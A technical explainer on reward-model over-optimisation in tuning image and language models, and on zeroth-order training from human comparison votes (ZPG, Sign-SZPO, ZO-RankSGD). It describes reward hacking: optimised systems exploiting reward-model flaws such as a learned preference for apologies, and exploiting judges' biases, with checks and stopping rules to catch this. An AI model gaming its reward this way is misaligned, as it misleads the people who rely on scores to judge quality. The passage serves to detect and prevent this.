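The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes GARDO, a more selective approach for image generators. GARDO penalises only samples on which the reward model is highly uncertain, so it does not discourage ordinary improvements. It also gradually updates the reference model used for the KL penalty. These updates keep the penalty from holding the system back after real progress, but they can let a slow-growing exploit become part of the reference.

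Ensembles use less memory with zeroth-order methods than with backpropagation through the reward, because the models can run one after another without keeping their intermediate results. Scoring with three equally large models still takes three times as much computation as scoring with one.

#### Held-out judges

A held-out judge is a scorer that never influences an update. It can be a separately trained reward model or a panel of people, and it should score the unperturbed system on prompts kept out of training. DRaFT and DAS have the same aesthetic scores, so they would look equally good without a held-out judge.

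The judge is no longer independent once its scores influence the outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes systems that repeatedly revise their work for a judge model. The judge's score can keep rising while the quality falls. Picking the best of 50 checkpoints by the judge's score causes a milder form of the same problem, because it favours checkpoints that the judge overrates by chance. The developer should therefore reserve some human ratings for a single final comparison. With 400 pairs of answers, the share of ratings that favour the tuned model has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split.

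A second reward model can share the first one's errors, so developers should also test for specific flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. To test for this flaw, a developer can insert an apology into a hundred ordinary answers and score them again. The change in scores measures the error directly, without a training run.

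#### Stopping rules

Early stopping requires no change to the score. At regular intervals, for example every 20 updates, the developer scores the unperturbed model with both the reward model and the judge on the same held-out prompts. If the judge's score is more than two standard errors below its best value at two checks in a row, the developer stops the run and returns to the best checkpoint. The standard error should be that of the paired difference between the current and best checkpoints.

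A developer using evolution strategies can rebuild any earlier version of the model from the original weights and the saved seeds and scores, provided that the software reproduces the same arithmetic. For 500 updates at a population of 30, the seeds and scores take up less than 200 kilobytes.

The choice of signal matters more than the schedule. Visible collapse is too late a signal. Lee and colleagues took their DRaFT and DDPO results from the last checkpoint before what they considered over-optimisation, but ImageReward had already fallen far below its starting value by then.

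*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* measured the effect of stopping evolution strategies early, though with rule-based rewards. Performance on earlier tasks stayed stable when training stopped after 100 updates per task, but fell when it ran for 300. Stopping early also lowered accuracy on the current task, for example from 76.5% to 68.1% in chemistry.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

Some signs of over-optimisation appear in the outputs before the judge's average score changes. For images, Liu and colleagues list artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) adds repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns to the list. The table pairs these and other signs with their likely causes.

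| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while the held-out judge's score falls | Over-optimisation, or random drift that the reward model does not detect | Add noise with standard deviation $\alpha\sqrt{t/K}$ to the original weights and see whether the judge's score falls as far |
| The score peaks and then falls on the training prompts | Noise in the updates | Restart from the peak with half the learning rate or a larger population |
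| The score rises on training prompts but not on new ones | Overfitting to the prompts | Train on more prompts and compare again |
| Answers grow longer or share a stock phrase | A bonus for that feature in the reward model | Add the feature to ordinary answers and score them again |
| Images share one style or contain repeated patterns | A reward model that favours a narrow style | Measure diversity for a fixed set of prompts and ask people to compare the images |
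| The reward models in an ensemble increasingly disagree | Outputs unlike those in their training data | Have people rate the outputs with the most disagreement |
| The combined score rises while its main part falls | An added bonus that is easier to earn | Record each part separately and give the bonus only to answers of adequate quality |
| Other abilities decline while the task score is steady | Continued drift after learning has stopped | Test earlier checkpoints on the same abilities |

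## Estimating gradients from comparisons without a reward model

Penalties, ensembles and early stopping limit the damage from a reward model's errors, but the optimiser still relies on that model's score. A developer can instead drop the reward model and ask judges to compare outputs from the current system with outputs from a perturbed copy. If most judges prefer the perturbed copy's outputs, the perturbation is probably in a direction that improves the system, and the size of the majority indicates how steeply the system improves in that direction.

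### From votes to a slope

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the same prompt, one from the current model and one from a perturbed copy, and 60 of them prefer the perturbed copy's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies the training of reward models, a vote share $p$ implies a difference in reward of

$$r_1-r_0=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41$$

With $n$ votes, the standard error of this difference is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, or 0.20 here. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.005 to 0.81, so the true difference could be anywhere from nearly zero to about twice the estimate. If the perturbation has length 0.1, the estimated slope along it is 4.1, with an interval from 0.05 to 8.1. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 2,500 votes.

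These votes all concern a single pair of answers. To compare the two models, the developer needs many pairs and has to convert each pair's votes separately before averaging. Suppose the perturbed model's answer is better by 3 points in half the pairs and worse by 1 point in the others, so its average lead is 1 point. The expected vote shares are 95% and 27%. Pooling them gives 61%, which converts to a lead of only 0.45 points.

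### ZPG and its block-coordinate version

Zhang and Ying build a training method on this conversion, called ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient). They designed it for agents that act over several steps, so the judges compare trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. For a language model, a trajectory can be one answer. Let $F$ be the link function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability of a vote. Each update works as follows:

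1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and form the perturbed system $\theta+\mu v$, where $\mu$ is the perturbation distance. This corresponds to $\sigma=\mu/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate.
2. Run both systems $N$ times to get $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to $M$ judges and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the perturbed system's trajectory.
4. Trim any share below $\Delta$ to $\Delta$, and any share above $1-\Delta$ to $1-\Delta$.
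5. Convert each share to a difference in reward, average the differences, and update:

$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}F^{-1}(p_n)\right)v,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\hat g$$

Without trimming, a unanimous vote would convert to an infinite reward difference. Zhang and Ying set the trimming level $\Delta$ from the largest possible reward difference. If that is 5 points, $\Delta$ is 0.0067 under Bradley–Terry, and a unanimous vote counts as 5 points. This can still be a large overestimate, because ten judges will all agree 28% of the time when the true difference is 2 points. Averaging over more pairs does not remove this bias, but asking more judges about each pair reduces it.

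The block-coordinate version, ZBCPG, perturbs only $k$ of the $d$ parameters, randomly moving each up or down by $\mu/\sqrt k$. A developer can use it to tune a single layer, or have several machines work on different blocks of parameters at once. In a simulated test, splitting the work into more blocks sped up learning, but each block had fewer judges per pair and the final policy was worse.

### Why fine perturbations need so many votes

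Small perturbations require many votes, even when the outputs contain no noise, because each vote is only a yes or a no. Near an even split, the standard error of the converted difference is about $2/\sqrt n$ for $n$ votes, however small the true difference is. Halving the perturbation distance roughly halves the difference, so the same relative accuracy takes about four times as many votes.

The first row of the table is the example above, and each later row uses a smaller perturbation. The third column gives the number of votes needed for the standard error to be a quarter of the true difference.

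| True difference | Expected vote share | Votes needed | Chance that 100 votes favour the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.041 | 51.0% | 39,000 | 42% |
| 0.0041 | 50.1% | 3.9 million | 49% |

These numbers are based on the assumption that judges respond to even the smallest difference. If two answers are identical or look equally good to everyone, judges guess, and extra votes add no information. Larger perturbations avoid this but increase smoothing bias.

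### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG and ZBCPG approach a point where the true objective is nearly flat. This may be only a local optimum. For a task with $H$ steps and a run of $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the gradient, at an update picked at random from the run, is at most of order

$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt N}$$

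The first term is the usual error from zeroth-order optimisation, and more updates reduce it. The second comes from having too few judges per pair, and the third from comparing too few pairs. All three grow with the number of parameters $d$.

In the worst case, bringing the gradient's squared length down to $\epsilon$ takes at most on the order of $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$ votes in total. Doubling the number of parameters $d$ multiplies this bound by 256, and halving the target length of the gradient multiplies it by about 1,000. The bound is impractically large for a language model with billions of weights, but fewer votes may be enough in practice.

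The proof also requires a moderate perturbation distance $\mu$. In standard theory for noise-free scores, $\mu$ can shrink as the run gets longer, but here the error from converting votes grows in proportion to $d/\mu$. The recommended $\mu$ shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of judges and pairs, so using 10,000 times as many of both would reduce it tenfold.

### ZPG in simulation

The published tests of ZPG used simulated judges, programs that had access to the true reward and voted at random with the probabilities given by the link function. Zhang and Ying trained an agent to collect rewards on a five-by-five grid, where each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy had only 100 parameters. Every update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 judges per pair, or a million votes.

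The final policies from ZPG and ZBCPG had average returns of 1.94 and 1.91, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward model and 1.71 for online DPO. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.09, so the lead over PPO is small. The uncertainty comes from repeated evaluations of the final policies and may not cover differences between training runs.

In another test, the judges identified the better trajectory slightly more easily when the pair was presented in one order than in the other. ZPG still outperformed the baselines, even with a much smaller panel, although its performance fluctuated more during training. However, Zhang and Ying gave ZPG the correct link function for these judges, while the baselines used the Bradley–Terry model. A developer working with real people would not know the correct link function.

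### Sign-SZPO needs only the majority

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes the need to know the link function. It draws a perturbation $v$ from a normal distribution, collects votes comparing the perturbed system with the current one, and moves the parameters by $\alpha v$ if the majority prefers the perturbed system and by $-\alpha v$ if it doesn't. If the perturbations are small and the majorities are correct, the average move points exactly along the gradient.

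Like z-scoring, a majority vote discards the size of the difference. With 101 judges, a vote of 51 to 50 moves the parameters as far as a unanimous vote, so near-even votes produce full-length steps that are mostly noise.

The majority can also favour the worse policy, even if every judge always picks the better of two trajectories. Zhang and Ying give an example in which one policy always earns 1 point. The other earns 2 points with probability $q$, and otherwise earns 5 points a fifth of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Its average is $1+q$, so it is better whenever $q>0$, but it wins a comparison with probability only $0.2+0.8q$. At $q=0.25$ it averages 1.25 points but wins only 40% of the time, so collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to favour the worse policy.

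One remedy is to have judges compare batches of trajectories, since the average of a large batch is close to the policy's true average. The smallest difference that votes can reliably detect falls at least as fast as $H/\sqrt D$, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the batch size. But people may struggle to compare twenty long answers with another twenty. ZPG avoids the problem in principle by converting each pair's votes before averaging, but only if it uses the right link function and enough judges per pair.

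The convergence guarantee for Sign-SZPO reflects this limit. Its bound on the gradient's length grows with $\sqrt d$. The part of the bound due to vote noise scales inversely with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The rest depends on the smallest detectable difference and does not shrink with more comparisons of the same batch size.

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, training a network with about 6,000 parameters for 1,000 updates. Each update used one pair of trajectories and 101 simulated judges. The judges followed either the Bradley–Terry formula or a linear one. ZPG, PPO and online DPO assumed Bradley–Terry in both cases. The table gives the average final return over 50 random seeds.

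| Method | HalfCheetah, Bradley–Terry | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, Bradley–Terry | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Keep whichever version wins | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. ZPG still learned well because the wrong link function preserves the direction of the difference and distorts only its size, much as a badly chosen learning rate would.

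The reward model's score for PPO's policy rose during training while the policy's true return fell below that of the starting policy, a clear case of over-optimisation. But PPO used a reward model that was trained before policy tuning began and not updated afterwards. PPO would have been a stronger baseline if its reward model had been updated during the run. ZPG and Sign-SZPO also had the advantage of momentum, through the AdamW optimiser.

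### ZO-RankSGD ranks several outputs at once

Ranking five pictures gives more information than casting a single vote. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) introduced ZO-RankSGD, which perturbs the current point $m$ times and has a judge rank the best $k$ results. The algorithm then takes every pair whose order is known and averages the differences between the better and the worse perturbation.

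Ranking the top three of five pictures gives the order of nine of the ten pairs. The best picture beats the other four, so its perturbation gets weight 4/9. The runner-up beats three and loses to one, which gives 2/9. The third beats two and loses to two, so it gets zero. Each unranked picture loses to all three ranked ones and gets −3/9. A complete ranking would give the same evenly spaced weights as rank normalisation.

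If the judge picks only the best picture, showing more pictures has a limited benefit, because every comparison involves the same winner. Part of the variance bound falls only when the judge ranks more of the pictures. Tang and colleagues also have the judge choose the step size by comparing the current picture with the results of steps of several lengths. If the judge prefers the current picture, the system takes no step.

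Tang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a point where the objective is flat, at a rate of order $\sqrt{d/T}$ after $T$ updates. The proof assumes that the rankings contain no mistakes, and Zhang and Ying point out that this makes the problem deterministic. In the noise-free theory, very small perturbations are better, but Tang and colleagues advise keeping them large enough for people to see the difference.

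Unlike the tests of ZPG and Sign-SZPO, the image experiment used human feedback. People ranked pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from perturbed versions of its input noise, and the method used the rankings to update the noise. Tang and colleagues report that a few rounds of feedback greatly improved the detail in the pictures. A useful comparison would be best-of-N with the same number of pictures shown, since people who look at dozens of pictures will probably find a better one even without a gradient estimate.

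### Fresh votes or a reward model

These methods need many votes because each vote gives information only about the slope near the current system. After a few updates the developer needs new votes, whereas a reward model trained on old votes can score any number of later outputs. If each comparison takes 30 seconds, one update in the grid experiment would take about 8,300 hours of human work. At the same rate, the robot experiments would take 50 minutes per update and about 840 hours for a whole run. ZOPrO is a compromise because it uses its judge's choices to update a reward model, which then scores the perturbations.

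Language-model developers can also avoid a separate reward model by using DPO on stored comparisons, if they can backpropagate. Zhang and Ying mainly object that DPO's derivation fails when the environment responds at random. This matters for robots and for language models that browse the web, but not for models that write a single answer, because adding a given token to the text always has the same result.

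Without a reward model, the optimiser has no learned score to exploit, but it can still exploit the judges. If people prefer confident answers to correct ones, the gradient estimated from their votes will favour confidence, and collecting more votes will only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

A slight bias in judging can stop progress when perturbations are small. Suppose judges choose the first answer they see 52% of the time when the two are equally good, and the developer always shows the perturbed model's answer first. A perturbation that shifts the vote by one percentage point then gets 53% of the votes if it helps and 51% if it harms. With enough votes, Sign-SZPO would accept both helpful and harmful perturbations and drift at random. Randomising the order of the answers fixes this particular bias.

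Zhang and Ying suggest replacing people with AI judges to reduce the cost. An AI judge is also a learned network, so this brings back the risk of over-optimisation. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends ZPG to networks of cooperating agents. It provides a convergence proof and simulations but does not test the cost of human judgements.

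Direct comparisons are most practical when there are few directions to test and the differences are easy to see. For example, after optimising a model against a reward model, a developer could ask people to compare the original with versions that keep half or all of the weight change. ZO-RankSGD uses the same idea to choose its step size. A few hundred votes per comparison may be enough, because these models differ far more than two slightly perturbed copies do.
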